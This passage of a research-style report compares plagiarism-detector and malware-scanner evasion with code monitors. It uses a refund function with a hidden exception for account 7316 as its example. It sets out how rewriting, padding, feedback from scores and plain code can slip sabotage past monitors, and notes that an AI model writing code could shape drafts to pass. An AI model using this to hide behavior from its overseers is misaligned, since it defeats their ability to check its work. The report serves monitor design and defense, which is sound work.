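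The scores varied widely between runs. Three attempts by the same model on the same project, with the same instructions, scored 48, 2 and 39 percent. Differences between runs with the same setup accounted for 61 percent of the variation in scores, and the choice of model accounted for almost none. An author can exploit this by running the agent several times and keeping the lowest-scoring version, much as Mossad keeps going until it reaches its target. For every combination of project and model, at least one of the three runs scored below 18 percent.

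Low scores like these have already been cited in a public dispute over a software license. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a widely used Python library that detects how a text file encodes its characters, used a coding agent to rewrite the library and released the new version under a more permissive license. The library's original author objected that people who had seen the old code could not drop its license. The maintainer replied that JPlag found at most 1.29 percent similarity between the two versions. Moumoula and colleagues take no side on the license, but their agents had access to the original code and still produced rewrites with scores in the range of unrelated code. A score of 1.29 percent could therefore come from a rewrite based on the old code or from one written independently.

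These agents were better than GPT-4 at producing working programs, but each project had only five or six test cases, which ran between 20 and 58 percent of the original's lines. Forty-six of the 54 rewrites passed, and 34 of those also scored below 25 percent. It is unknown whether the untested code in those 34 still did what it used to.

### Time, reliability and visible traces

Inserting useless statements is the reliable disguise that takes the least effort. On the short C assignments, Mossad usually finished within four to eight minutes. Sağlam and Schmid later ran it against JPlag on 20 C++ programs from assignments averaging more than 100 lines, and it took a median of 24 minutes on one assignment and 48 on the other. That is slower than the original results suggest, but Mossad runs unattended. The method is also the safest for the author, because the compiled code stays the same and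 so the program behaves the same. A refactoring tool also preserves behavior if its rules are correct, but it lowers the similarity scores less.

Coding agents took longer, averaging about 80 minutes per project including repairs, for programs that could be thousands of lines long. They are unreliable on any single attempt, but trying again takes the user little more effort than pasting in the instructions again. The unreliability therefore matters mainly to someone who has no tests to identify a good result.

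Inserting code leaves a trace because it makes the program longer. In Sağlam and Schmid's runs, programs roughly doubled in size before JPlag's score fell to 25 percent. A copy that matched no other program at all would also stand out in a class where the average pair scores 28 percent, but a teacher would notice it only by checking the lowest scores as well as the highest.

Human readers may miss the additions. Devore-McDonald and Berger had 30 doctoral students in a teaching course grade a mix of real student programs, Mossad's copies and programs scrambled by an ordinary code obfuscator (a tool that makes code hard to read, usually to protect it from theft). The graders' average ratings for the copies were within a sixth of a standard deviation of those for real work, on both design and readability. None of them reported anything odd about the copies when asked to note anything the instructor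 should know. But they had only two minutes per program and did not have the original to compare it with. The study also used short assignments, and a 250-line program that grew to 500 lines might look stranger.

The same graders marked the obfuscated programs down by 1.7 standard deviations for design and 1.1 for readability. Ordinary obfuscators are also poor at fooling plagiarism detectors. The best one that Devore-McDonald and Berger tried replaced names with long strings of meaningless characters, but about a quarter of its outputs still had Moss similarity scores between 40 and 98 percent. It also added patterns that made obfuscated versions of different programs resemble each other.

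Agents' rewrites have no such obvious signature. On the first project they ranged from 1,700 to 9,600 lines, against 5,800 in the original, so length is little help in identifying a copy. Moumoula and colleagues looked for subtler traces, such as the outside libraries a program uses. The rewrites kept 54 percent of the original's libraries, while unrelated projects shared only 10 percent. But the versions the researchers wrote themselves for comparison also shared 54 percent. Programs that do the same job tend to need the same libraries. The comparison is weak, because there was only one version per project and its author had read the originals, but it suggests that much of the apparent evidence of copying came from the task. Only the record of the agent's session showed that it had worked from the original.

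Traces are useful only if somebody reads the program. In a Twitter poll by Devore-McDonald and Berger, 65 percent of the 128 respondents said they inspected almost none of their students' code by hand. In a longer survey of 50 faculty members, 65 percent said they inspected nearly all of it, so the two polls evidently reached different people. Among the faculty who inspected little, 85 percent spot-checked only the pairs that Moss scored highest, and a well-disguised copy does not appear among those pairs.

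## What the plagiarism results do and do not show about hidden behavior

If software can rewrite a copied program until a plagiarism detector no longer recognizes it, perhaps an untrusted author could get hidden behavior past a code monitor in the same way. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. An equivalent rewrite keeps any hidden behavior.
2. A detector that scores a program's form changes its verdict when the form changes.
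3. Code monitors score form, at least in part.
4. The author of the code can rewrite it cheaply.

So the author can cheaply change the monitor's verdict.

### How well each step holds up

A rewrite that is equivalent to the original keeps any hidden behavior by definition, as long as equivalence covers the effects that matter. Such a rewrite is hard to produce in practice. *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes a tool that rewrites finished Linux and Windows programs to make them hard to analyze. After the tool rewrote a package of 93 standard Linux utilities, they passed all 210 of the package's own checks. But the rewritten Windows Calculator crashed on division by zero, although its other calculations were correct. A careless rewrite could also disable hidden behavior without anyone noticing, since that behavior depends on a case that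 ordinary use rarely reaches. An author who planted the exception for account 7316 can guard against this by testing that account.

The plagiarism research gives strong evidence that detectors that score the form of code produce different results when that form changes. But a rewrite affects a detector only if it alters the features the detector uses, so renaming identifiers has no effect on JPlag.

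Experiments on Moss and JPlag cannot show whether code monitors rely on how code is written, and this varies between monitors. A checker that compares all four paths of the refund function with the stated policy judges only what the code does. Many trained models rely on how the code is written, according to *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 149 papers. It reports that accuracy at finding security flaws often collapses after simple rewrites that don't change what the code does.

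Mossad and the coding agents showed that rewriting code takes little effort for someone working unobserved. An AI model that writes code for a monitored project may not need to rewrite anything, because it can choose the form of its first draft. But its developer can record every draft, limit how many attempts it gets and require short, readable code, whereas a student who hands in only a final version faces none of these checks.

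The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a rewrite can change a verdict without helping the author avoid detection. A copier can make edits at random, since almost any edit that breaks up matching runs lowers a similarity score. An author hiding behavior needs the verdict to change from "flagged" to "passed", and a random rewrite might instead make an innocent-looking program look suspicious.

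### From virus signatures to behavior

Detecting malware is a closer comparison than detecting copied homework, because it also involves looking for bad behavior that a program's author wants to hide. Virus scanners traditionally store signatures, which are byte or instruction sequences from known malware, and flag any program that contains one. *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (2008), by Mila Dalla Preda and colleagues, explains that obfuscation easily defeats this method because it changes the malware's syntax but not its intended behavior, and signature matching checks only syntax.

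In 2005, Mihai Christodorescu, Somesh Jha and colleagues proposed a detector that matches templates of behavior instead. One template describes a program that unpacks itself, in which a loop reads data from one area of memory and writes it to another, and the program then jumps to what it has just written. Renaming the processor's registers or adding irrelevant instructions does not prevent a match. Dalla Preda and colleagues proved that this detector catches every variant that certain common obfuscations can produce. Their proof assumes that the detector's supporting tools, such as the one that works out the order in which instructions can run, are always correct.

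Moser and colleagues showed how to make such tools fail. Their rewriter replaced constants in a program, such as memory addresses, with code that always computes the same value but hides it from anyone who reads the code without running it. In one version, recovering the value with certainty requires solving an NP-hard logic problem, and computer scientists do not expect any program to solve such problems quickly in every case.

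Moser and colleagues tried the rewriter on three worms (malware that spreads by copying itself). One behavior-based detector, which looked for a program that looks up its own file name and then copies that file, caught all three originals and none of the rewritten versions. The rewriting interfered at several points, any one of which would have been enough to prevent detection. The tool that translates machine code into readable instructions could not follow the order in which the program's instructions run. Even with that problem removed, the detector could not determine which library functions the program called, or whether both calls used the same file name. Moser and colleagues argued that the 2005 template detector would fail for similar reasons, but they did not test it.

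This was a small test of one detector, but it showed a general weakness of matching behavior, which works only if the monitor can first determine the behavior from the code. A monitor that reads source code avoids the problems with machine code, but Python and JavaScript programs can hide calls in much the same way by assembling a function's name, or even new code, while they run.

The disguise also made the Linux programs more than three times as large on average, and programs that do a lot of computing took about 50 percent longer to run. Someone spreading a worm would hardly care, but a reviewer of proposed source code would probably notice.

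### Malicious packages after rewriting

Package registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) let almost anyone publish code for other programmers to install. Attackers use them to spread packages that steal passwords or give a stranger control of the victim's computer. A scanner that checks new packages therefore does nearly the same job as a code monitor.

In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) tested such scanners on 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless Python packages. They rewrote the malicious packages in ways meant to preserve what they do, such as encoding text, renaming functions, adding useless code and calling functions in less usual ways. They set each detector to flag 1 percent of the harmless packages. The best model, which combines many decision trees, caught 95 percent of the malicious packages before rewriting and 24 percent afterward.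 GuardDog, a widely used scanner with hand-written rules, caught 7 percent before and 1 percent afterward.

Retraining the best model on some of the rewritten packages raised its detection rate from 24 to 87 percent, even against new rewrites aimed at the retrained model. But those rewrites used the same techniques as the training rewrites. The gain was also much smaller on packages uploaded to PyPI over 80 days. Among these, the retrained model found six more obfuscated packages than the original but two fewer plain ones, and both caught only about 69 percent of all malicious uploads.

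In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector, PyGuard, with ten others on Python packages. They also ran an off-the-shelf obfuscator on 1,050 malicious and 1,019 harmless packages. The obfuscator renamed variables, encoded text and scrambled control flow. The table gives results for six of the detectors.

| Detector | What it examines | Malware caught, original | Malware caught, obfuscated | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, obfuscated |
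|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RF | statistics about the package | 78% | 47% | 87% | 66% |
| Cerebro | behavior sequences, read by a neural network | 86% | 77% | 89% | 78% |
| GuardDog | hand-written rules | 94% | 81% | 94% | 90% |
| Hercule | rules for five types of behavior | 84% | 83% | 89% | 84% |
| SocketAI | source code, read by language models | 88% | 87% | 91% | 84% |
| PyGuard | order of actions, plus a language model | 99% | 99% | 99.5% | 98% |

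SAP-RF missed far more malware after obfuscation. Hercule and SocketAI caught nearly as much as before but raised more false alarms, and the share of SocketAI's alarms that were correct fell from 92 to 82 percent. The false alarm problem was much worse for the language model GPT-4.1 working alone. Its accuracy fell from 97 to 69 percent, and 637 false alarms made up nearly all its errors on the obfuscated packages.

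GuardDog does much better here than in Montaruli and colleagues' test, partly because more false alarms were accepted here. It flagged about 4 percent of harmless files in the PyGuard study, while Montaruli and colleagues allowed only 1 percent. The before-and-after comparison is also imperfect, because the obfuscated packages were only part of the original test set. One crude scanner, Bandit4Mal, even caught a larger share of the malware after obfuscation.

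PyGuard reduces code to a list of actions, such as "create socket" and "establish connection", and compares the list with patterns from known packages. The obfuscator did not change the order of those actions, which gave PyGuard an advantage. The result does not show how well PyGuard would work against a rewriter designed to disrupt that order.

A scanner can also fail because a file is too long. In June 2026, attackers compromised a JavaScript package with more than 100,000 weekly downloads and hid their code in a list of over 1.3 million numbers. The file was 4.5 megabytes, more than many language models can read at once. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) found that scanners built on language models could analyze only 69 to 86 percent of 512 large files. A tool that decoded and shortened the files first raised this to at least 98.8 percent and reduced the miss rate by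 up to 18.6 percentage points. A monitor should never mark a file as passed if it could not read it.

Behavior that waits for a condition is especially hard to catch. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious npm packages. On average, the tools caught only 52 percent of the packages that check their environment before acting. *PyFEX* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of PyLocky, which encrypts its victims' files but sleeps on any machine with less than four gigabytes of memory, including many test machines.

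Their tool runs both sides of every branch in a program, whether or not the condition holds. A detector built on it found 212 previously unknown malicious packages on PyPI in 90 days. Applied to the refund function, the tool would enter the branch for account 7316 without guessing the number, but a person or monitor would still have to recognize that approving the refund there breaks the policy.

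Most malicious packages make no attempt at disguise. In the npm study, 80 percent used no evasion technique. Montaruli and colleagues found signs of obfuscation in 26 percent of the malicious packages their models detected on PyPI, and *MalGuard* (2025) reports that most malicious packages mainly obfuscate the values they pass to functions. Guo and colleagues attribute the low rate of evasion on npm to the lack of a mandatory scan before publication, which gives attackers little reason to disguise their code. An author who faces a monitor should not be expected to show the same restraint.

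### Looking different and looking innocent

A plagiarist only has to make a program look different from the original, and nearly every possible program does. Code with hidden behavior has to look innocent, so a monitor can treat needless complexity as a warning sign, which Moss and JPlag never do. For example, useless statements that pad a program should be a reason to inspect it more closely.

On a public registry, this defense causes many false alarms. Companies obfuscate legitimate packages to protect their intellectual property, and Wang and colleagues consider it unacceptable to raise false alarms by flagging all obfuscated Python code. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe earlier tests in which language models consistently flagged obfuscated code that only printed "Hello, World!". But a company that monitors its own AI model can require readable code. After a false alarm, it only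 has to ask the model to rewrite the function more plainly.

Treating complex code as suspicious does not help catch hidden behavior that is simple from the start. In Guo and colleagues' npm study, one statistical detector caught 87 percent of the malware from 2021 but only 39 percent of the malware from 2023. Attackers had switched to small, plain packages that were statistically indistinguishable from harmless ones, rather than becoming better at disguise. The refund exception is just as plain, consisting of two ordinary lines in a ten-line function.

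A monitor may also have the advantage of secrecy, because it can withhold its score. Mossad could check the similarity score after every change, and Montaruli and colleagues' rewriter likewise used the detector's confidence score to choose its next change. Under this guided rewriting, Montaruli and colleagues' random forest, another model made of decision trees, lost 87 percent of its detections. SAP-RF, a model of the same type, lost about 40 percent to the ready-made obfuscator in the PyGuard study. The packages, rewrites and alarm thresholds all differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence that feedback matters.

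Withholding the detector's score helps less if the code's author can learn the result another way. An AI model learns a little each time its code is accepted or sent back, and an outside attacker can practice on a similar detector. The simpler versions of Mossad also did nearly as well without seeing any scores.

The monitor is also at a disadvantage because it usually has no original to compare the code with. Devore-McDonald and Berger assumed that instructors have every solution a student might copy. They excluded students who pay someone to write a new program, because no existing detector can match a program with an original it doesn't have. Similarly, nobody has an honest original of the refund function, so the monitor has to compare the code with its stated purpose.

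Doing so is difficult because harmless and harmful programs use the same operations. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a JavaScript function that starts another program can run a routine build step or give an attacker remote control, and the call itself doesn't show which. Their npm study also suggests how much a reference helps. IntelGuard and SocketAI ran on the same language model, but SocketAI had it judge the code alone, while IntelGuard first retrieved examples of known malware for comparison. IntelGuard caught 49 percentage points more of the malware. Such examples help most with attacks that resemble earlier ones, and a catalog of known malware is unlikely to contain an unauthorized exception for one shop's account 7316.

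### When simplifying code erases the evidence

Simplifying each program before judging it, as plagiarism detectors do, can remove details that a monitor needs to detect hidden behavior.

Suppose the shop's policy also approves every request from account 9999, which staff use to test the system. A refund function that follows this policy would include the line `if account == 9999:`. One with hidden behavior might differ only in having `if account == 7316:` on that line. Moss and JPlag would turn both functions into the same tokens.

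Let r(p) be the simplified version of program p, and suppose the monitor sees only r(p). If a rewrite T does not change the simplified version, so that r(T(p)) = r(p), it cannot change the verdict. This is why simplification makes a monitor robust. But if an honest program p and a dishonest program q have the same simplified version, so that r(p) = r(q), they must also get the same verdict. The monitor will either miss the dishonest program or flag the honest one, and training cannot prevent this. A good simplification gives the same form to programs that behave alike and different forms to programs that behave differently. The tokens that plagiarism detectors use do not distinguish programs that differ only in a number, and here the number is the only visible sign that the exception is unauthorized.

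Sometimes a program's values are the only recognizable part left after rewriting. When Moser and colleagues ran four commercial virus scanners on three rewritten worms, two scanners missed all of them, but McAfee and AntiVir each caught two. Both had signatures that covered bytes in the worms' stored data, which the rewriter had not changed. But after the researchers overwrote those bytes, McAfee could no longer detect even the original worms. A monitor should keep a program's values, but it cannot rely on recognizing particular ones.

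Discarding code carries a similar risk. Some detectors use slicing, which keeps only the statements connected to sensitive operations such as sending data over a network. *Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) reports that slicing removed almost 90 percent of the harmless code and kept more than 73 percent of the malicious features. But for 44 percent of the malicious packages, slicing left nothing, partly because obfuscation had hidden the connections. The study excluded those packages, so its 87 percent accuracy applies only to packages that still had code after slicing.

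Slicing would probably work poorly on the refund function as well. The function sends nothing and opens no files, and returning "true" is not on any general list of dangerous operations. A monitor that uses slicing would need to be given the information that this particular "true" releases money.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' tool also slices code and shortens values, but it shortens only long values, and only after trying to decode them, so a four-digit account number should survive that step. A tool can also miss evidence because it doesn't read the files that contain it. In the npm study, tools that analyze only program code could not detect 21 percent of the malware, because the attack was elsewhere, for instance in the file that specifies how npm installs the package.

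### Which findings carry over

Some of the plagiarism findings apply to any tool that judges code, including monitors that look for sabotage. A rewrite can change a verdict only if it changes a feature the verdict depends on. Automatic rewriting takes no more skill against a monitor than against a plagiarism detector, so designers should not assume the effort will deter anyone. Letting the code's author see the detector's score is dangerous in both settings. Mossad showed this for Moss, and Montaruli and colleagues showed it for package scanners.

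The success of inserted code against plagiarism detectors carries over only partly to code monitors. Useless statements might confuse a monitor or obscure the hidden behavior, but they are also grounds for suspicion. A dependence graph should help a monitor handle reordered statements, as it helped a plagiarism detector, but only if the graph keeps the values that distinguish account 7316 from account 9999.

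The similarity scores can't be used for monitoring, because a score of 12 percent measures how far a program has moved from a known source, and a monitor usually has no such source. JPlag performed well against other plagiarism detectors, but that doesn't show which of two monitors would catch the refund exception. A monitor also can't assume that a changed number makes no difference.

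## Normalizing code before checking it

Normalization turns equivalent ways of writing code into one standard form before the check. If it succeeds, even a crude detector gives the same result for the original code and the rewritten code.

Plagiarism researchers have tried to normalize code using ordinary compilers, dependence graphs and lists of rewriting rules. They have also tried leaving the code unchanged and loosening the criteria for a match.

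### Compiling first

An optimizing compiler already does much of this normalization. It discards names and layout, deletes calculations whose results the program never uses, and computes constant expressions such as `2 * 100` in advance. Devore-McDonald and Berger tested this as a defense against their own tool, Mossad. They compiled the programs to assembly code (a readable form of machine instructions) at a high optimization setting and submitted the result to Moss, which accepts assembly. The compiler removed Mossad's insertions on all three of their assignments.

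That result was close to guaranteed, because Mossad keeps only insertions that leave the compiled program unchanged. Other rewrites may survive compilation, because a compiler deletes useless code only if it can prove it is useless, and it would struggle with something like the disguised constants that Moser and colleagues used against malware detectors.

The method also creates false matches. Compilers add standard instructions at the start and end of each function, so unrelated programs share code that neither programmer wrote. Devore-McDonald and Berger considered this a more serious problem than having to trace each match back to the source by hand, though they did not measure it. They also doubted that the method could work for Python, Ruby or JavaScript, which usually run without producing clean assembly code. The refund function is in Python, so its owner could not use this defense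 as it stands.

Researchers have tried similar ideas for finding code clones, which are duplicated passages in a software project. Maisch and colleagues review several of these studies. In 2010 Ian Davis and Michael Godfrey compared compiler-generated assembly, an approach that has to handle each platform's quirks. Oleksii Kononenko and colleagues found in 2014 that clone detection can give substantially different results on Java source code and on its compiled form, especially in large systems. Selim and colleagues improved detection of near-copies by using both forms together. Ragkhitwetsagul and Krinke decompiled Java programs, turning the compiled code back into source code so that ordinary clone detectors could find matches obscured in the original source. But clones usually arise by accident, so these studies don't show how well the methods work against an author trying to evade them.

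Compiling the code before the monitor checks it would preserve the exception for account 7316, because a correct optimizer doesn't change a program's outputs. It can still erase differences that matter for security, such as whether a function wipes its secret key, as in D'Silva and colleagues' example. This doesn't weaken the monitor if the shop uses the same compiler for the real program, because the key then stays in memory whether or not the source code wipes it.

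### Removing dead code and sorting the rest

Sağlam, Brödel and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization*, describe a method that needs no compiler output. It works on the tokens that JPlag already extracts:

1. For each statement, record which variables it reads and writes, whether it has an effect beyond changing variables (such as printing), and whether other statements can safely move past it.
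2. Build a dependence graph, with an arrow from each statement that writes a variable to each statement that reads the result. Add further arrows between statements whose order matters.
3. Delete every statement that does not lead, through some chain of reads and writes, to a statement with an effect beyond variables.
4. Sort the remaining statements by their distance from the start of the graph. If several are equally far away, order them by token type.

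Their example is the short method that prints the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10. This is a disguised copy:

```java
void printSquares() {
    int i = 1;
    boolean debug = false;
    while (i <= 10) {
        int square = i * i;
        i++;
        println(square);
    }
}
```

The original has no `debug` line, and it prints the square before increasing `i`. The normalizer always keeps the loop and the print statement. It also keeps `square`, which the print statement reads, and `i`, which controls the loop. Nothing reads `debug`, so the normalizer removes that line. The last two statements in the loop must both come after the calculation of `square`, but neither depends on the other. They are equally far from the start, and the normalizer puts them in its fixed order.

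| Original | Disguised | Dead code removed | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| method start | method start | method start | method start |
| variable | variable | variable | variable |
| | variable | | |
| loop start | loop start | loop start | loop start |
| variable | variable | variable | variable |
| apply | assign | assign | apply |
| assign | apply | apply | assign |
| loop end | loop end | loop end | loop end |
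| method end | method end | method end | method end |

JPlag then compares the token lists as usual. Comparing the graphs themselves would be too slow for a whole class of students. This method added less than a second to a check of 626 tic-tac-toe programs and about six seconds to a check of 434 much longer board-game programs.

On Java assignments, the method almost completely reverses the effect of inserting useless statements. Sağlam and Schmid found that these insertions lowered the median similarity between copies and their source to 20 percent or less, and that the method restored it to between 97 and 100 percent. The median for unrelated programs changed by at most 1.2 percentage points on any assignment. Reordering alone did little to hide copying, since Sağlam and colleagues measured average similarities of at least 90 percent after it even without the method.

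The results for C++ were much weaker, with medians of 43 and 39 percent after normalization. The C++ and Java copies were made with different insertion tools, so the tool, the language or both may explain the gap.

The method cannot undo changes that replace one kind of token with another. For example, turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop creates no dead statements to remove, and sorting does not restore the original tokens. Normalization gave no benefit against refactored copies.

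### Merging matches across small gaps

Any effective disguise has to break up long matches, so *Mitigating Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detectors via Subsequence Merging* (Sağlam, Niehues and colleagues) presents a method that repairs the breaks, whatever caused them. The method looks for two matching runs of tokens that follow each other in both programs with no other match between them. If both runs are long enough and the gap is small enough, it joins them and deletes the unmatched tokens in the gap. It repeats this until no more runs can be joined, and only then discards runs below the minimum match length.

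Merging raises the score for the square-root method and its disguised copy from 27 to 82 percent. Before merging, with a minimum match length of 3, only the run "variable, loop start, variable" was long enough to count. Merging joins it to the two shorter runs that follow it in both programs, "apply, assign" and "loop end, method end", to make one run of seven tokens. Deleting the gaps leaves eight tokens in the original and nine in the copy, so the score is 14/17, or 82 percent.

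The original square-root method and the squares method do different jobs, but they share a run of four tokens, "method start, variable, loop start, variable", followed by the same two short runs. Merging produces a run of eight tokens and deletes three tokens from the square-root method, which leaves eight in each program. The score is 100 percent, so the squares method is rated as more similar to the original than the disguised copy is. JPlag's real minimum for Java is 9 tokens, which would rule out both merged runs, but the example shows why merging is risky for short programs.

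By default, each run must have at least two tokens and the gap can average no more than six tokens. Sağlam and colleagues chose these values by testing many combinations on real assignments. Accepting shorter runs or wider gaps would catch more copies but also join more chance matches. Even at the defaults, median similarity between unrelated programs rose by 2 to 3 percentage points on four of their five assignments and by about 9 on the fifth, which had the shortest programs.

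JPlag offers both of these defenses, but users have to turn them on. Its documentation lists match merging as an option, with the same default values. A copy of the option list on Ecosyste.ms also includes token normalization, for Java and C++ only.

### How much the two defenses recover

Sağlam and Schmid tested the defenses separately and together. The table shows how many percentage points separated copies from unrelated programs. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest median among the assignments.

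| Rewriting | No defense | Normalization | Merging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, Java | −1 to 20 | 81 to 100 | 8 to 51 | 80 to 93 |
| Insertion, C++ | 7 to 10 | 26 to 34 | 26 to 27 | 61 to 62 |
| Refactoring, Java | 8 to 19 | 7 to 18 | 18 to 36 | 17 to 35 |
| GPT-4, Java | 22 to 67 | 22 to 69 | 31 to 78 | 30 to 76 |
| GPT-4, C++ | 10 to 29 | 7 to 24 | 10 to 37 | 7 to 36 |

Combining normalization with merging helps most against insertion in C++, where it raises the typical copy to about 74 percent similarity. Normalization removes some of the inserted statements, and merging bridges many of the remaining gaps. In Java, normalization accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and adding merging slightly reduces the separation between copies and unrelated programs because it raises the scores of unrelated programs.

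The largest gain on any assignment was 22 points against refactoring, all from merging, and 19 points against GPT-4. But on one C++ assignment, turning on both defenses reduced the separation for GPT-4's copies from 10 points to 7. The average result is therefore a poor guide to how the defenses will perform on a particular kind of program.

These tests used copies made without regard to the defenses. Sağlam and Schmid also ran Mossad on 20 C++ programs with the defenses turned on, so it could check its progress against the stronger detector. It still reduced the copies' similarity to its target of 25 percent. With both defenses, this took a median of 110 minutes per program on one assignment and 190 on the other, about four times as long as without them. The disguised programs typically grew to more than four times their original length.

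Sağlam and Schmid conclude that the disguise has become impractical, since it takes hours and produces absurdly long programs. That is convincing for a student with a deadline and a teacher who may look at the file. The wait might not deter an AI model or a patient attacker, though the added length would be hard to hide from any monitor that checks for it. The target was also fairly easy, because unrelated programs on these assignments typically score only 10 to 15 percent. The experiment covers only C++, where normalization is weakest, so it doesn't show whether Mossad could do the same to Java programs.

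### Nocte: rewriting every program to a common form

Maisch and colleagues designed Nocte to handle the refactoring that defeats token normalization. It starts from a code property graph, which combines a program's grammatical structure with the order in which its parts run and the dependencies between them. Nocte applies 14 rewriting rules to this graph. Each rule specifies a pattern and its replacement, often with conditions to ensure that the change preserves behavior. Nocte applies each rule until no matches remain, including any created by its own changes, before moving to the next. It also removes dead code and sorts independent statements, much as token normalization does. Finally, it converts the graph back into tokens for JPlag.

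Maisch and colleagues illustrate the idea with their square-root method, whose loop changes as follows:

| Step | Original | Disguised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `for (int i=0; i<n; i++) { double d = sqrt(i); d++; println(d); }` | `int i = 0; while (i < n) { double d = sqrt(i); println(++d); i++; }` |
| Turn "for" into "while" | `int i = 0; while (i < n) { double d = sqrt(i); d++; println(d); i++; }` | no change |
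| Replace `d` with its value | `int i = 0; while (i < n) { println(sqrt(i) + 1); i++; }` | the same |
| Move the increment into the call | `int i = 0; while (i < n) { println(sqrt(i++) + 1); }` | the same |

After normalization, both versions of the code have the same form, so their tokens match completely. The first step can convert "for" loops to "while" loops or the reverse, but it must use the same direction for every program. A tool that did both would never finish, because it would keep converting the loops back and forth.

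The 14 rules would not fully convert the programs to this form. The rule for replacing a variable with its value applies only if the program uses the variable exactly once and only reads it, but both versions also increase `d`. Nocte removes that difference another way, by listing the tokens of an expression in the order in which its parts run, so `d++; println(d);` and `println(++d);` both become "assign, apply".

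Even a simple rule, such as one that turns "for" loops into "while" loops, can change what a program does. In a Java "for" loop, `continue` skips the rest of the body but still runs the increment. If the rule moves the increment to the end of the "while" loop's body, `continue` skips it too, and the loop may run forever. A correct rule has to handle that case or leave the loop unchanged.

The other rules remove empty methods and classes, move constants back to the only class that uses them, undo unnecessary wrapping of values, and put certain "if" statements into a standard order. Nocte separated refactored copies from unrelated programs by 76 to 92 percentage points on the four Java assignments, compared with 23 to 39 points for merging alone. Nocte also matched token normalization against insertion, with a separation of 80 to 99 points.

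Nocte appears to cause only a modest increase in false alarms. Similarity between unrelated programs rose, but Maisch and colleagues class the increase as small on the two assignments with longer programs and negligible on the other two. The figures above already include this increase because they measure separation from unrelated programs. Nocte is slower than token normalization and took more than nine minutes to process the board games, but that hardly matters for a weekly or monthly check.

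### What Nocte's test leaves unproved

The refactoring tool in this test made only changes that Nocte's rules address. The test was still a real check on whether the rules work, because Maisch and colleagues built the tool and Nocte on different software, and the tool applied its changes repeatedly and in combination. The test shows that Nocte can undo these changes even when they accumulate, but it can't show how often a real code author would make only changes that the rules address.

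Nocte had a negligible effect on GPT-4's copies, which were a more independent test because GPT-4 wasn't limited to those changes. This is partly because many of the copies were already quite similar to their source, which left less similarity to recover. But the tic-tac-toe copies typically scored low enough to leave plenty of room for improvement, and even there a randomly chosen score with Nocte would be higher than one without it only about 53 percent of the time.

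Maisch and colleagues found changes to loops that their rules did not cover, different algorithms, and calls to different library functions in GPT-4's programs. They could add rules for the loops, but they consider new algorithms and library calls out of scope, since recognizing that two sorting methods give the same result takes much more than matching a pattern in a graph.

A longer list of normalization rules would help, but Rice's theorem means that no list can be complete. If a normalizer were perfect, comparing a refund function's normalized form with that of a function known to follow the policy would always show whether the refund function followed it too, and the theorem rules out a test that always works. Any real normalizer therefore misses some equivalent rewrites, gives the same form to some programs that behave differently, or sometimes fails to finish.

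Normalization can miss even simple rewrites. The three-line refund function replaces a series of "if" statements with one logical expression, and none of Nocte's 14 rules would turn one version into the other, even if someone adapted them to Python. Maisch and colleagues acknowledge that there are countless ways to rearrange "if" statements. Some of these use a condition that always has the same value when the program runs but is too complicated for a cautious analysis to recognize as constant.

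A list of rules therefore protects only against rewrites that somebody foresaw. This limit matters most when a language model rewrites the code and makes many different kinds of changes even under the same instructions, as GPT-4 did here. Developers can collect rewrites that change their monitor's verdict and add rules for them, but they should expect the next model to produce others.

### Why a monitor should keep the original

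Some rules that suit a plagiarism detector would be dangerous in a monitor. Nocte removes methods that only return a constant, because they are weak evidence of who wrote a program. If the shop kept its refund limit in such a method and a dishonest author raised the limit, Nocte would delete the only evidence. Nocte also removes methods that immediately stop with an error, although an unexpected crash could itself be sabotage.

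Removing dead code is safe only if the normalizer accounts for every way a statement can have an effect. In Python, even reading an object's attribute can run other code, so a line whose result is never used may still do something. If the normalizer deletes such a line and the monitor checks only the remaining code, the monitor will miss whatever the line did.

Sağlam and colleagues normalize only JPlag's internal tokens and show teachers the unaltered programs, partly because an investigation of misconduct should rest on what the student handed in. The unaltered code may also contain oddities left by an attempt to hide copying, which are themselves evidence. Maisch, Hagel and Bartel (2025), in *Towards Robust Plagiarism Detection in Programming Education*, add that similarity between two programs before normalization is a strong sign of copying, which the normalized versions no longer show.

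Maisch, Hagel and Bartel therefore tried giving partial credit for similar tokens, such as the starts of a "for" loop and a "while" loop, without first making them identical. On GPT-4's rewrites, this increased the separation by only 1 to 6 percentage points. On tic-tac-toe, it also raised the median similarity of unrelated programs from 6 to 13 percent.

A monitor can check both the original and the normalized code and flag the program if either looks bad. Rewrites that the normalizer undoes can't remove a flag on the normalized code, because they leave that code unchanged. Checking the original can still catch padding, strange constants or a line that the normalizer wrongly deleted. Checking both causes more false alarms, since a harmless program has to pass two checks.

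The monitor can also compare the code before and after normalization. If removing dead code shrinks a 400-line function to 100 lines, someone should check why the other 300 were there. Ordinary programs also contain some dead code, such as unused variables and debugging leftovers, so the monitor's builder would first have to measure how much they usually shrink.

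## Checking what the program does: dependences, test runs and proofs

A monitor can examine how a program's statements affect one another, what happens when the program runs, or what can be proved about it, instead of relying on a list of rewriting rules. These methods give progressively stronger guarantees, but they also require more inputs, such as a trusted program for comparison or an exact statement of what the code must do.

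### Matching dependence graphs

Most disguises barely change a program's dependence graph. *GPLAG* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2006) describes a plagiarism detector that compares these graphs directly, whereas JPlag's normalizer uses them only to clean up and sort tokens. GPLAG draws one graph per function. Each declaration or statement is a point labeled with its type, such as "assignment" or "return". As in JPlag's normalizer, arrows show where one statement uses a value that another sets. Other arrows run from each condition to the statements it controls.

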